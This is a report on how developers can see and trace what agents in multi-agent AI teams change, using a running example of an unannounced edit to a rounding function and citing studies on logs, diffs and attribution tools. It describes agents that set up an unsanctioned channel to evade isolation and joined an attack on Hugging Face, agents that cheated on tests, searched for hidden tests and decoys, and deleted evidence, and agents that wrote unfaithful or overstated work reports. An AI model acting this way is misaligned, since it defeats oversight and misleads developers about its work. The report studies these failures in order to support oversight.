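A developer can limit who reads what only if agents keep to the channels they have. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had intended to isolate from each other during a cybersecurity evaluation set up their own message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. More than 50 agents joined the board within a few hours of the first message, and about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July.

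The agents soon added structure to their chat. They used words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to manage shared resources, and one agent became a coordinator, assigning work to hundreds of others. New arrivals also adopted the board's aims quickly. About 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, more than 90 per cent joined in, although they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. They did so partly because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

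OpenAI did not collect the board's messages until 20 July, twelve days after the first one. It later disclosed that agents had been using unsanctioned boards in training since May. The case shows that an official chat can look orderly while agents coordinate somewhere else. We can't infer from it how often agents create such channels in ordinary work, because many of the agents in the July incident had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, which drove them to look for ways to cheat.

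### Can an open channel correct its own mistakes?

An open channel also lets everyone who might correct an error see it. Anthropic tested part of this by giving an agent partly overlapping reports from four sources. One source lied at a set rate, and nobody told the agent that any source might be unreliable. As that rate increased, Claude Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent. An agent with only one source would have had no other reports to compare it with.

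Warnings from other agents can greatly reduce cheating. In one of Vaid's experiments, a chat message that named the faulty test and the rule cut the number of cheating agents from 54 to 18 out of 84. In another, each agent saw the work of six teammates, one of whom had cheated. Of 80 agents, 61 cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. In the networks, warnings from honest agents kept cheating at 12 per cent instead of 30. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a brief warning about self-spreading ideas in an agent's instructions made it almost immune to them.

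But the warning has to come early. After the same chat warning, 20 per cent of Vaid's agents cheated if the record hadn't labelled the cheat, but 82 per cent did if the record showed it as accepted. Adding a single line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying only from 96 to 68 per cent. Where the warning appears also matters. When an honest agent left a note above its own code in the record explaining why it had stopped, 78 of 84 agents still copied the cheat, compared with 81 without the note.

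Many models also give too little weight to a lone agent that disagrees. In Anthropic's version of the test in which each agent holds different facts, groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 per cent for groups running on other Claude models. Anthropic notes that all the models understood in the abstract that consensus isn't necessarily evidence, but they didn't reliably act on it.

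The evidence therefore supports letting every agent object, while making it harder for a claim to gain official status. Vaid recommends marking code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and suggests studying whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop them spreading. Xie and colleagues built software that splits messages into separate claims and blocks any that conflict with confirmed ones. It kept the false claim out of the final result in at least 89 per cent of runs. In the export job, B could still post its belief about the accounts department immediately, but it would have to cite the comment, and A would have to read that comment before deleting the column.

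## What can a person reading the chat not see about what each agent changed?

B's false claim about the accounts department appeared in the channel, where someone could have objected to it, but an agent can also change something without mentioning it. Suppose the shop's export and invoice programs both use a small function that rounds amounts to whole cents. While adding the currency column, B changes that function to round exact half cents to the nearest even cent instead of always rounding up. As a result, $2.125 becomes $2.12 instead of $2.13. B then posts "currency column added, all tests pass", which is true. Two weeks later, the shop's accountant finds invoices that are a cent too low, and the developer has to find out why.

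### Three records of one change

The agents' work leaves three records. The transcript contains what the agents wrote to each other, the action log contains what they did, and the diff shows which lines of which files now differ. The table shows what the developer could learn from each about the rounding function.

| | Transcript | Action log | Diff |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed? | Nothing about rounding | B edited the file with the function | The exact lines, before and after |
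| Who changed it? | No answer | Agent B, if the log separates the agents | The name on the saved version, which may not be B's |
| When? | No answer | The time of the edit | The time when someone saved or merged the version |
| Why? | No answer | Clues, such as a test that failed just before the edit | No answer, unless B left a comment in the code |
| Did anyone agree? | No sign that B asked | Whether another agent opened the file, but not whether it agreed | No answer |

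If the developer searches the transcript for "rounding" and finds nothing, either the function is unchanged or nobody mentioned the change. The diff shows whether it changed. If it did, the log shows that B made the edit. A failed test just before the edit would suggest why, but the developer would still be guessing.

Other questions can be answered only from the transcript. If B had asked whether anyone minded and A had said no, that exchange would appear nowhere else. Destefanis and Aste likewise learned only from the transcripts that their invoice teams had discussed rounding, because the finished code didn't show it.

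### What agents leave out of their reports

Most of the evidence on how much agents leave out comes from single agents reporting to a person. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded coding agents on 37 repair tasks. In each task, the agent investigated a problem, fixed it, tested the fix and assessed the remaining risks. The researchers turned facts from the full records into 4,799 questions about failures, progress, decisions and risks, then had a language model answer the questions from different parts of the record.

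The model scored 52.0 per cent with only the agent's reports and the user's instructions, 73.6 per cent with everything that had appeared in the terminal, and 92.7 per cent with the complete record, which included the agent's reasoning. The agents themselves scored 93.6 per cent when asked the questions directly. A developer can therefore learn a lot by asking an agent while it still has its context, but has to know what to ask. In one task, an agent working on the web framework Django discovered that some users might get a server error if they changed their password and then used another device. A reader of its progress reports could not have worked this out.

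Two people classified a sample of the missing information. One attributed 55 per cent of it to facts that the reports mentioned in too little detail rather than omitted, and the other 59 per cent. For example, one report mentioned a test with a fake database program but didn't identify the two test scripts or explain what each did. Adding another brief mention of such facts made no measurable difference to the score, but adding evidence from the record raised it by 19 percentage points.

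Part of this gap is harmless, because a supervisor doesn't need every fact about a run. But the gap was 36 points on the questions that two other models both labeled relevant to supervision. The readers in the experiment were also models, and a person might read the same reports more or less carefully.

Reports can also contain false claims. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents. In 37 per cent of them, the agent's own records contradicted or didn't support at least one claim. The paper also analysed 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user objected, and 69 per cent of these overstated how well the work had gone.

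In one session, an agent added code to create missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist in time. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new code discarded every database instruction that began with a comment, and all of them did. A quick look at the diff would have seemed to confirm the agent's report, since the edit was real. Resolving a false claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and about 13 minutes of agent time. In a team, other agents may also build on a false claim before anyone objects. The paired agents in CooperBench had no way to check each other's reports.

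*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) concludes that agents' descriptions of their changes are generally coherent with their edits. It compares pull requests, which are proposed changes with a written description, from agents and from people. On one measure of how closely the description matched the diff, agents averaged 0.94 and people 0.93. But a high similarity score doesn't rule out a small, important omission. B's message would probably score well too, since it accurately describes most of what B did. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) warns that agents write these descriptions without human oversight, so misleading ones could appear in large numbers.

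### Where the trail from a change to an agent breaks

After finding the changed lines, the developer has to find out which agent changed them. This is easy if each agent saves its work under its own name, but many teams don't do this.

If agents B and C both edit the rounding function in a shared folder before anyone saves a version, the diff shows their combined result but not which agent made which change. If each agent works in its own copy, someone has to reconcile the two versions later. In *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026), one developer said that reconciling had taken longer than doing the tasks one after the other would have.

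Merging can also hide who made each change. Git records an author for each saved version, but developers can combine many versions into one when they merge. If A merges everyone's work this way, the history may credit A with B's edit. The risk is greater in teams where some agents specialise in merging, as in the largest Agensh team, because the agent named on the merge may have written none of the code.

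Names don't help if the three agents share the developer's account, because every record then names the developer, who may not have known about the edit. Separate credentials for each agent, like those at Anthropic, avoid this problem. But if successive sessions of the same agent share an account, the developer still has to work out which session made the change.

The action log can have gaps too. Most agents can change a file either with an editing tool, which records the file's name, or with a terminal command. Destefanis and Aste recorded only the use of file tools. In ten runs (about 0.6 per cent), an agent created the required program through the terminal, so the file records did not show any agent writing it. A log of terminal commands would have filled the gap, but it might show only that an agent ran a script. The developer would then have to read the script to learn which files it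 changed.

A diff compares two points in time, so it misses anything an agent did and then undid. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) tested agents on projects with planted code that they could run by accident. The code ran in 62 trials. The agents expressed awareness of a risk at some point in 46 of these, but they mentioned the security problem in only 13 final reports, and in some reports they wrongly denied that the code had run. In two trials, an agent deleted or overwrote the file the planted code had left. The final files then showed no sign that the code had run, and the only remaining evidence was in a separate log of the file system.

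Agents can also influence each other without exchanging messages, as they did through the shared store. A person looking for the source of a number in the store would find no messages about it in the chat. Abrahamsson and colleagues therefore recommend treating any shared cache or folder as a communication channel and recording who wrote each entry.

### The search for the hidden tests

A diff shows only changes, so it doesn't reveal which files an agent read. This mattered in Destefanis and Aste's experiments, where hidden tests decided whether a team had succeeded. The prompts neither told agents to look for the tests nor prohibited it. After the main experiment, the researchers found that agents had opened the hidden tests in 234 runs and the model solution in 77.

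The researchers then ran 244 more teams of eight agents with the real files out of reach and decoys in their place. In 80 per cent of these runs, at least one agent opened the decoy for the hidden tests, although it contained only a placeholder. In 66 per cent, an agent opened the decoy for another agent's private instructions. The true figures may be higher, because they didn't record files that agents read through the terminal.

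This search was not visible in the success rates or the finished programs. The researchers could measure it only because they had recorded which files each agent opened. The agents don't seem to have been hiding anything, since they openly reported what they found in the main experiment. Someone reading the transcripts might therefore have noticed the search, but would have had to read hundreds to learn how common it was. All the agents ran on the same model, so teams using other models may search more or less often.

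### Reading the messages afterwards

For *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) interviewed five Microsoft developers about how they find out what went wrong in a team of agents. A single task could produce 50 to 100 or more text-heavy messages. The developers printed them all to the screen, saved the output as one text file, and read it after the run ended.

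Researchers built AGDebugger, a tool that lets a developer pause a team of agents, go through its messages one at a time, and send new ones. The tool saves the state of every agent before each message, so the developer can return to an earlier point, rewrite a message, and see what the agents do differently. An overview shows each message as a coloured block and starts a new column each time the developer restarts from an earlier point.

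Fourteen people experienced with language models tested AGDebugger on failed attempts at two research questions. One question was how many times a particular New York Yankees player had batted in 1977. The two attempts contained 71 and 90 messages, about 6,400 and 7,200 words.

Six participants looked for the errors, using the full version of AGDebugger for one attempt and a version without restarts or the overview for the other. They had 15 minutes for each attempt and spent about ten minutes reading before they tried an edit. Five preferred the full version, but their descriptions of the errors were equally good with both. The other eight participants received a list of the known errors and had half an hour to steer one attempt to the right answer, which two managed to do. All eight edited at least one message, and they gave the restart feature an average rating of 4.9 out of 5. AGDebugger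 let people test an explanation, but there is no sign in this small study that it helped them find the error.

These long records came from a team of an orchestrator and four specialists that used messages labeled by type, not a freeform chat. This structure let software sort the messages by sender and type, but people still had to read them.

Later studies suggest that a better layout can speed up the reading. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that shows an agent's actions, files and terminal output in separate views. Eight people answered questions about recorded runs with this interface and with an existing one that contained the same kinds of information. They averaged 90 seconds per question with the new interface and 145 with the old one. Accuracy was also higher with the new interface, at 93 per cent compared with 80, partly because one person scored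 only 50 per cent with the old one.

An agent's log can be as wrong as a chat message if it records what the agent tried to do rather than what it did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with twelve people who checked the work of a web-browsing agent. In one case, the agent's log listed three food items added to a shopping cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. The participant would have had to compare the log with the cart to notice the error.

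In the last of the three studies, a new interface listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. In the earlier studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. An orderly discussion between agents could easily give the same impression.

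Long and colleagues came closest to studying how people supervise a whole team of agents. They had 16 developers run several coding agents at once, with and without ParallelPilot, a tool that plans the work, logs each session and shows progress on a dashboard. The developers completed an average of 5.7 out of 6 tasks with the tool and 4.2 without it. They also rated their understanding of overall progress at 6.1 out of 7 with the tool and 3.4 without it.

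Their sense of control and success in redirecting agents didn't improve significantly. When asked which setup made the output easier to check, nine saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose the ordinary setup. One developer felt a "tendency to just keep going forward" and was less likely to inspect the work deeply. With such a dashboard, our developer would know at once that B had finished the currency column, but might be no more likely to notice the rounding function.

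None of these four studies tested people following a freeform chat between agents, but they suggest that a tool can show people how far the work has got without showing them what has changed.

### Can another agent reconstruct what happened?

A developer who can't read everything might give the records to an agent and ask it what happened. *SlackBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works, using 140 tasks based on staged research projects led by people, with several agent sessions as research assistants. The records contain about 3,000 messages in 15 Slack channels, 14 code repositories and nine shared documents. Each agent session had its own Slack and GitHub account, so it is easier to tell which session did what than it would be if the team shared one login.

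The researchers tested 33 combinations of model and software, and all but five scored below 66 per cent. The best, Gemini 4 Argon with Google's Antigravity, scored 80 per cent. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 74 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 60 per cent. The best agents came close to human performance: three researchers who hadn't helped build the benchmark, and who were allowed to use AI tools, averaged 84.5 per cent.

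When a team had only discussed adding something, agents often treated the plan as proof that the work existed. If asked about a section of a paper that nobody had written, an agent might invent its contents from nearby files. Similarly, if B had posted "I'll leave the rounding function alone" but later changed its mind and edited the function, an agent could treat the post as proof and report that the function was unchanged.

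Agents also tended to judge how much people had contributed by how many messages they sent. That measure can be badly wrong for a team of agents, because the surplus agents in Destefanis and Aste's teams of eight sent most of the messages.

Models also sometimes gave misleading answers to questions based on a false assumption. When asked whether the team had solved a problem with one service, GPT-6.1 Sol began with "Yes" and noted only at the end that its evidence concerned a different service. GPT-6 Astra gave this kind of answer in 25 per cent of the tasks that had no valid answer, compared with 8 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. A developer who asks "Why did A change the rounding function?" might therefore get a plausible reason even if A never changed it.

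SlackBench doesn't test whether an agent can trace a line of code to its author. If the records are complete, this is easier than many of the benchmark's tasks, but no agent can recover the reason for a change if nobody recorded it.

### What a shared channel makes visible

Companies that sell shared channels argue that these channels make agents' work easier to see. Salesforce's *Agentic coding is now multiplayer*, which introduces Slack Code, says that work one person does with an agent outside Slack is currently "invisible to everyone else". In a shared channel, colleagues can stop an agent that goes off course, and the history stays searchable after the work ends. Anthropic, whose channels are open by default, likewise recommends recording decisions where people and agents can find them.

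In a shared channel, unlike in private sessions, people with relevant knowledge can speak up without waiting to be asked. If the developer ran all three agents in a terminal, the accountant might not know that anyone was working on the export. In the channel, the accountant could see the plan and mention that the invoice program uses some of the same code. The channel makes it easy to see who is working on what, what they intend to do, and which decisions they have discussed.

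The channel shows what changed only if the agents post it. According to Slack's developer documentation (Slack, 2026), agents "can publish" diffs, previews and documents to the channel. If B publishes the complete diff, which includes the rounding function, a colleague could catch the problem before it affects any invoices. If B publishes only the part about the currency column, the channel looks just as complete to a reader, even though the rounding function is missing.

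Someone also has to read the diff. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94 per cent missed sabotage that a coding agent had inserted, most often because they barely reviewed the code. The amount of code to review is also growing. Jeff Wang of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, told Nuñez that everybody would soon be working with dozens of agents. A person still approves every merge, but Wang suspects that within about a year changes may be merged automatically.

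To protect people's attention, some teams at Anthropic have an agent whose only job is to decide which messages people should see. This makes sense if people would otherwise read nothing carefully, but it adds another point where a brief remark about rounding could get lost. Neither Salesforce nor Anthropic reports whether people in shared channels notice more unannounced changes than people working alone.

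### When the status fields look complete

Structured orchestration can have the same problem. Suppose B had filled in the typed handoff instead of writing to a channel. The form would name the orders file, its new version, the currency column and the number of rows changed, with the status "done". Every entry would be true, and the orchestrator's check would pass. But the form has no field for changes to other files, so the rounding function would stay hidden, and the developer might trust a complete form more than a casual message.

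Xu and colleagues' results also give little reason to trust a structured summary by itself. Their model answered 45 per cent of the questions correctly from the summary alone, compared with 52 per cent from the accumulated reports. The summary was less than half as long, so the comparison is weak evidence about which format is better, but it shows that a summary can leave out information needed to answer some questions.

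A message can also follow a protocol and still be false. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes an agent that claimed it couldn't access the web because its browser tool was switched off, although it could have fetched pages through the terminal. The researchers had to compare such claims with the state of each agent's workspace because the protocol didn't.

A form is more useful when software fills in facts from the logs, as in KC and Budathoki's structured notes. The orchestrator could fill in a "files changed" field this way, or a program could post a list of changed files to the chat after every edit. The file with the rounding function would then be listed whether or not B mentioned it.

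## Which records let people trace a change to the agent that made it?

A list of changed files would lead the developer to the rounding function, but any of the three agents could have edited it. The developer can try to work out which one did from the records of the finished job. Or software can attach an agent's name to every change as it is made, which takes preparation but leaves less to guess.

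### Finding the responsible agent in a finished log

Research on automatically tracing failures to the responsible agent began with *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), by Zhang, Yin and colleagues. They collected 184 failures from 127 teams of agents and asked language models to name the responsible agent and the step where it went wrong.

A failed run often contains several mistakes, so the researchers looked for the decisive one, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success with all earlier steps unchanged. For the shop's wrong invoices, the decisive mistake is B's edit to the rounding function. An agent that later copied a wrong total into a report only passed the error on.

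The best accuracy was 53.5 per cent for identifying the agent responsible for a failure and 14.2 per cent for identifying the step. People also found this hard. Three experts needed about 84 hours to label the failures, or 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their first answers. The guide *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that a later method reached 36.2 per cent for the step, but it still advises keeping people involved.

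*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) checks how each agent used the information it received. In one failed run, a program correctly found that Braintree and Honolulu were the US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the team gave that answer. A record of where the information came from would link the wrong answer to the program, even though the program was right.

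BLADE uses Jev, a model that gives probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. For each event in the log, Jev picks the earlier events that the event probably depends on, and BLADE keeps at most two of these sources. Jev then classifies whether the agent used each source correctly, misread it, accepted it without checking, repeated an error already in it, or repaired one. Finally, Jev processes the whole log with these findings and picks the decisive step, which can be one where it found no error.

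The researchers compared BLADE with seven other methods on 1,228 failed runs, using Jev for every method. The table compares BLADE with the simplest method, which gives Jev the whole log and asks it to identify the decisive step.

| Source of the failed runs | Errors | Right step, whole log | Right step, BLADE | Right agent, BLADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One, a team with an orchestrator | Natural | 24.1% | 31.0% | 58.6% |
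| Teams assembled by software | Natural | 50.0% | 54.0% | 66.7% |
| Magentic-One | Planted | 78.7% | 80.9% | 84.0% |
| DyLAN, a team that debates | Planted | 52.6% | 56.6% | 59.2% |
| MetaGPT, a pipeline | Planted | 54.3% | 65.4% | 65.4% |
| Average | | 52.0% | 57.6% | 66.8% |

BLADE had the best or joint best step accuracy in every group, and the other six methods averaged between 39.7 and 51.2 per cent. However, it found 81 per cent of the planted errors in Magentic-One but only 31 per cent of the natural ones. The lower figure is more relevant to a developer with a real failure. A decision that BLADE flagged as a misuse of information was also much less likely to be the decisive step when the errors were natural (11.9 per cent of cases, compared with 59.5 per cent for planted errors in Magentic-One).

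Better models probably account for much of the progress since 2025. In the natural Magentic-One failures, the best method Zhang and colleagues tested found about 9 per cent of the decisive steps, while Jev found 24 per cent without BLADE. The test conditions differed slightly, so this comparison is rough.

Zhang and colleagues' definition also assumes that only one agent acts at a time. In a freeform chat, B might change the rounding rule while C writes code that relies on the old one. Undoing either change could fix the result, so calling the earlier one decisive would be arbitrary. None of these methods can pick a step that is missing from the log, so they can't identify B's edit if the developer has only the chat transcript.

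### A separate identity for each agent

If every agent session has its own account and its own branch (a line of saved versions that stays separate until someone merges it), the developer doesn't have to guess which agent made a change. B would save its work under its own name on a branch for the currency column. Git can show which saved version last changed each line of a file, so the developer could look up the rounding rule and find B's name next to it.

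This works only if the team keeps the individual versions when it merges. Even then, if A later tidies the spacing on that line, Git lists A as the last to change it, and the developer has to look one version further back.

Git records whatever author name the agent's software supplies, so a wrong setting could save one agent's work under another's name. An agent can prevent this by signing each version with a private key that the other agents don't have.

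Separate branches make changes easier to trace, but they also hide unfinished work from the other agents, which caused many of the merge failures in ParallACT. A team that prefers a shared folder can instead have software log every edit with the agent's name. A list of claimed files is a poor substitute for this log, since agents in AgentRoom also edited files they hadn't claimed.

In *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), records link actions to permissions as well as to agents. Each agent runs as a process with its own identity. The software records what the agent is about to do before a protected action, adds the outcome afterward, and links both to the permission or human approval behind them. If the system crashes before the outcome is recorded, the software marks it as unknown and doesn't blindly repeat the action. The developer could therefore check whether anyone had approved B's edit. But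 an administrator with direct access to the database can alter these records.

### Recording how agents divide the work

A team's Git history contains the code that agents saved, but not the work they abandoned or the tasks they couldn't get. *Before the Pull Request* (Sarkar, 2026) describes a system called grite that records this missing activity. It keeps a task list inside the project's Git repository, separate from the project's files, so the list travels with the code and needs no central server.

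Suppose B wants to add the currency column. It first requests a claim on that task, and grite adds an event to its log with B's identifier, the time, the task and the result of the request. If C requests the same task, the log records the refusal. Grite also logs B's later updates and the closing of the task as events. Claims expire, so a crashed agent can't hold a task forever.

The log is append-only, so agents add events but never edit old ones. Each event's identifier is a hash, a code computed from the event's contents. If someone changes the contents later, the identifier no longer matches. But a hash doesn't prove who wrote the event, since anyone could write an event with B's name in it. Agents can sign their events to prove who wrote them, but grite doesn't require it.

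Every agent has its own copy of the log and exchanges events with the others through Git. The copies may receive events in different orders, but each one sorts them by time, then agent, then identifier before it rebuilds the task list. If two agents change a task's title, only the later title is kept, but if they add different labels, both stay. Sarkar tested hundreds of generated sets of events in random orders, and the copies always matched. A simpler tracker that stored each task as a whole record lost one of two labels added at the same time.

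Sarkar then ran up to 32 agents on a common pool of tasks. These are the averages for 32 agents:

| Arrangement | Finished work that repeated a teammate's | Conflicting edits | Different tasks finished per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 78% | 410 | 2.33 |
| Claims only | 64% | 138 | 3.84 |
| Claims and a shared record of finished tasks | 0% | 48 | 8.00 |

Claims stop two agents from doing a task at the same time, but once the first agent finishes and releases its claim, another can do the task again. To avoid this, agents also need to know which tasks are already finished.

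The log also contains failures that don't show up in pull requests. An agent whose claims are repeatedly refused may produce no code, and so no pull request. In a separate run with heavy competition for tasks, software found 128 such series of refusals when agents had only claims, and 12 when they also shared a record of finished tasks. When two agents race to close a task, the pull requests show only the winner's work.

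Sarkar built grite, as the paper states, and tested it with simple scripts working on abstract tasks. The fall to zero follows almost directly from the scripts' instructions to skip finished tasks. Language models may not check whether a task is finished. Abrahamsson and colleagues' agents, for example, rarely looked at their shared store a second time unless the prompt told them to. Agents can also ignore claims in grite, and Sarkar hasn't yet measured how often real agents would.

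grite wouldn't solve the invoice problem alone, because it records tasks and not the contents of files. Its log would show that B was working on the currency column that afternoon. Git's history would show the change to the rounding function, and B's name or signature would connect the two.

### One change in a standard vocabulary

Records from several tools are easier to connect if they describe events in the same terms. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, published such a vocabulary, PROV, in 2013. It has three basic categories. An entity is a thing, such as a version of a file. An activity is something that happens over time, such as an edit. An agent is whoever or whatever is responsible for an activity, such as a person or a program.

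In simplified PROV notation, the change to the rounding function and its effect on one invoice look like this:

```
used(edit-17, rounding-v4)
wasGeneratedBy(rounding-v5, edit-17)
wasDerivedFrom(rounding-v5, rounding-v4)
wasAssociatedWith(edit-17, agent-B)
actedOnBehalfOf(agent-B, developer)
used(invoice-run-88, rounding-v5)
wasGeneratedBy(invoice-2041, invoice-run-88)
```

The accountant can start with invoice 2041 and work backwards. Run 88 produced the invoice using version 5 of the rounding file. Edit 17 produced version 5, and B made edit 17. The developer can follow the same links forwards, from version 5 to every run that used it, to find all the invoices that may be wrong.

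*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 works on tracing what agents do. It finds that current formats record different parts of a run, and few cover messages between agents, tool calls, memory and changes to outside systems together. For teams of agents, the researchers want records of which agent introduced a claim, which agents checked or reused it, and which message carried it. With such a record, a developer could have traced the false statement about the accounts department to the comment that B misread.

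The survey also found no reports that the tracing systems it compared protect their records from later changes. This lack of protection matters less to developers debugging their own agents than to an outside auditor who has to rely on a log that the company under investigation could have edited. Signing can show that nobody altered a record afterwards, but the record may still have been wrong from the start.

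Wang and colleagues also recommend marking how each link entered the record. Software can log directly that B edited the file, but the claim that a failed test caused the edit is an inference, and B's own explanation is only B's account. A more detailed log doesn't change this, so a developer should be able to see which links the software observed and which someone inferred later.

### When only the text is left

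Sometimes none of these records are available. Someone may have copied the agents' report into an email, or a company may have deleted its logs for privacy. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) put information about which agent wrote what into the text itself.

The software slightly changes the scores that an agent's language model uses to choose each token, in a pattern that depends on the agent's secret key and the preceding words. A reader doesn't notice the change, but over a long enough passage the agent's choices lean towards its own pattern. An auditor who holds all the keys tests how well each agent's pattern fits each stretch of text, and marks a boundary where the best fit switches from one agent to another.

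In groups of four to six agents, a signal in the text made it possible to assign 82 to 87 per cent of tokens to the right agent. Language models that had to divide up text without the signal assigned at most 32 per cent correctly. The signal had no significant effect on accuracy in two sets of arithmetic and school mathematics problems, though the researchers tested this with only one small model.

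Recovering the agents' names also helps identify which agent caused a failure, but only partly. With complete logs, three methods named the responsible agent in 35 to 54 per cent of failures. When the researchers removed the names, accuracy fell to between 0 and 4 per cent. Using the signal to recover the names raised it to between 22 and 24 per cent.

Replacing names and addresses with placeholders leaves the signal usable, but heavy rewriting gradually erases it. This is a serious limit for teams of agents, which constantly summarise each other's messages. If agent A rewrites agent B's finding, the new text carries A's signal, so the auditor learns who chose the words but not who found the fact. The method also requires every agent to cooperate when it writes, and the researchers didn't test it against agents that try to remove the signal or forge another agent's. The auditor needs a passage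 of some length, so a one-line edit to a rounding function would probably be too short.

### A free conversation with a complete record

A team can coordinate in free text and still keep its work traceable. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scientist who ran three sessions at an X-ray facility in New York State with a team of agents. A lead agent coordinated specialists that operated the instrument, analysed images, chose where to measure next and reported results. They all wrote to each other in ordinary language, and the software kept every message.

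The session transcripts contained 1,362, 1,881 and 1,551 messages. They also recorded each change made with the agents' editing tools, including the file, the time, the author, and the text before and after. An audit could therefore connect what people and agents said to what they then changed.

Other agents did most of this audit. Language models labelled each message without seeing who had sent it, then extracted the ideas, decisions, findings and corrections. They linked each decision to the ideas behind it and to the edits that carried it out. A link counted only if at least two of three separate checks supported it. The audit connected 226 of the scientist's decisions to specific edits. The first edit for a decision typically came three or four minutes after it.

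In one case, the scientist wanted measurements as close together as 0.01 mm, and the lead agent confirmed the setting. The scientist then noticed in a plot that the points were still 0.05 mm apart. The agent that chose positions found the fault in its program and fixed it. The transcript alone would have shown that the team had agreed on 0.01 mm. With the edits attached, the audit could show who found the error and which change corrected it.

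The audit also found that between 59 and 68 per cent of corrections involved at least two participants in making, noticing or fixing the mistake. The lead agent introduced the most errors, between 45 and 61 per cent, and also caught more than any other participant in every session. A record that named only the last agent to edit a file would leave out most of this information.

The links between messages and edits are less certain than the edits themselves. Models from another company confirmed 79 to 94 per cent of the complete chains they checked, and a human annotator confirmed 62 to 86 per cent. A chain failed if any link was wrong, including who got credit for a step. Luthra and colleagues therefore rely on overall percentages and not on individual cases. A developer investigating one rounding function needs the individual case to be right, and the logged edit is stronger evidence for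 that than the reconstructed discussion around it.

This team was also more structured than a freeform shared chat. The agents had fixed roles, the lead sent about 70 per cent of the messages, and the measuring programs exchanged information through files in a set format. The experiment shows that such a team can use free prose and still have a detailed record of changes. It doesn't show how well the audit would work with hundreds of agents and no lead. All three sessions also had the same scientist and used the same software.

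### What complete records cost

Someone has to read the records or pay for a model to do it. At 15 seconds a message, a person would need almost eight hours to read the longest X-ray session, not counting the edits. Models are far cheaper. Guo and colleagues estimate that BLADE analysed all 1,228 failed runs for about $1.90, but it picked the wrong step in many of them. A sensible compromise is to have a model suggest where to look and a person check the edits there.

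Detailed records also contain private information. The action log could store customers' orders each time an agent opened the shop's export. Wang and colleagues mention passwords, confidential documents and agents' long-term memories as further risks, and recommend restricting access and deleting records after a set time. But deletion can remove evidence an auditor needs. Wang and colleagues also raise the option of protecting only the order of events and the links between them, so that an auditor could detect a missing entry without seeing what was in it. Security can also limit access to records. Luthra and colleagues published a cleaned excerpt from one session's audit, but the full data are available only on request, subject to the facility's security policy.

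Even a complete record doesn't establish why an agent acted. If a test failed just before B changed the rounding function, B may have wanted to make it pass or already planned the change. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that you can't tell a cause from something that merely happened around the same time by reading a finished transcript. They propose restoring the agent to a saved point, changing only the part of its history in question, and letting it continue. If B still changes the function when its history contains no failed test, the test probably wasn't the reason.

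One experiment, ChainSWE, used a similar comparison, which reading the logs could not have produced, to measure the effect of earlier work. Agents fixed 58.9 per cent of bugs when they started from correctly repaired code, but 36.5 per cent when they started from the code left by previous fixes.

Such reruns are difficult because the saved state has to include everything that affects what happens next. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with a scripted agent whose tools sometimes failed at random. They restored 24 saved states that looked identical to the originals. With a 20 per cent failure rate, 20 of the 24 continued differently from the original run because the saved states left out the position of the random number generator. Restoring that position made all 24 match. Language models also vary between runs, so a developer would have to rerun B several times with the failed test and several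 times without it.
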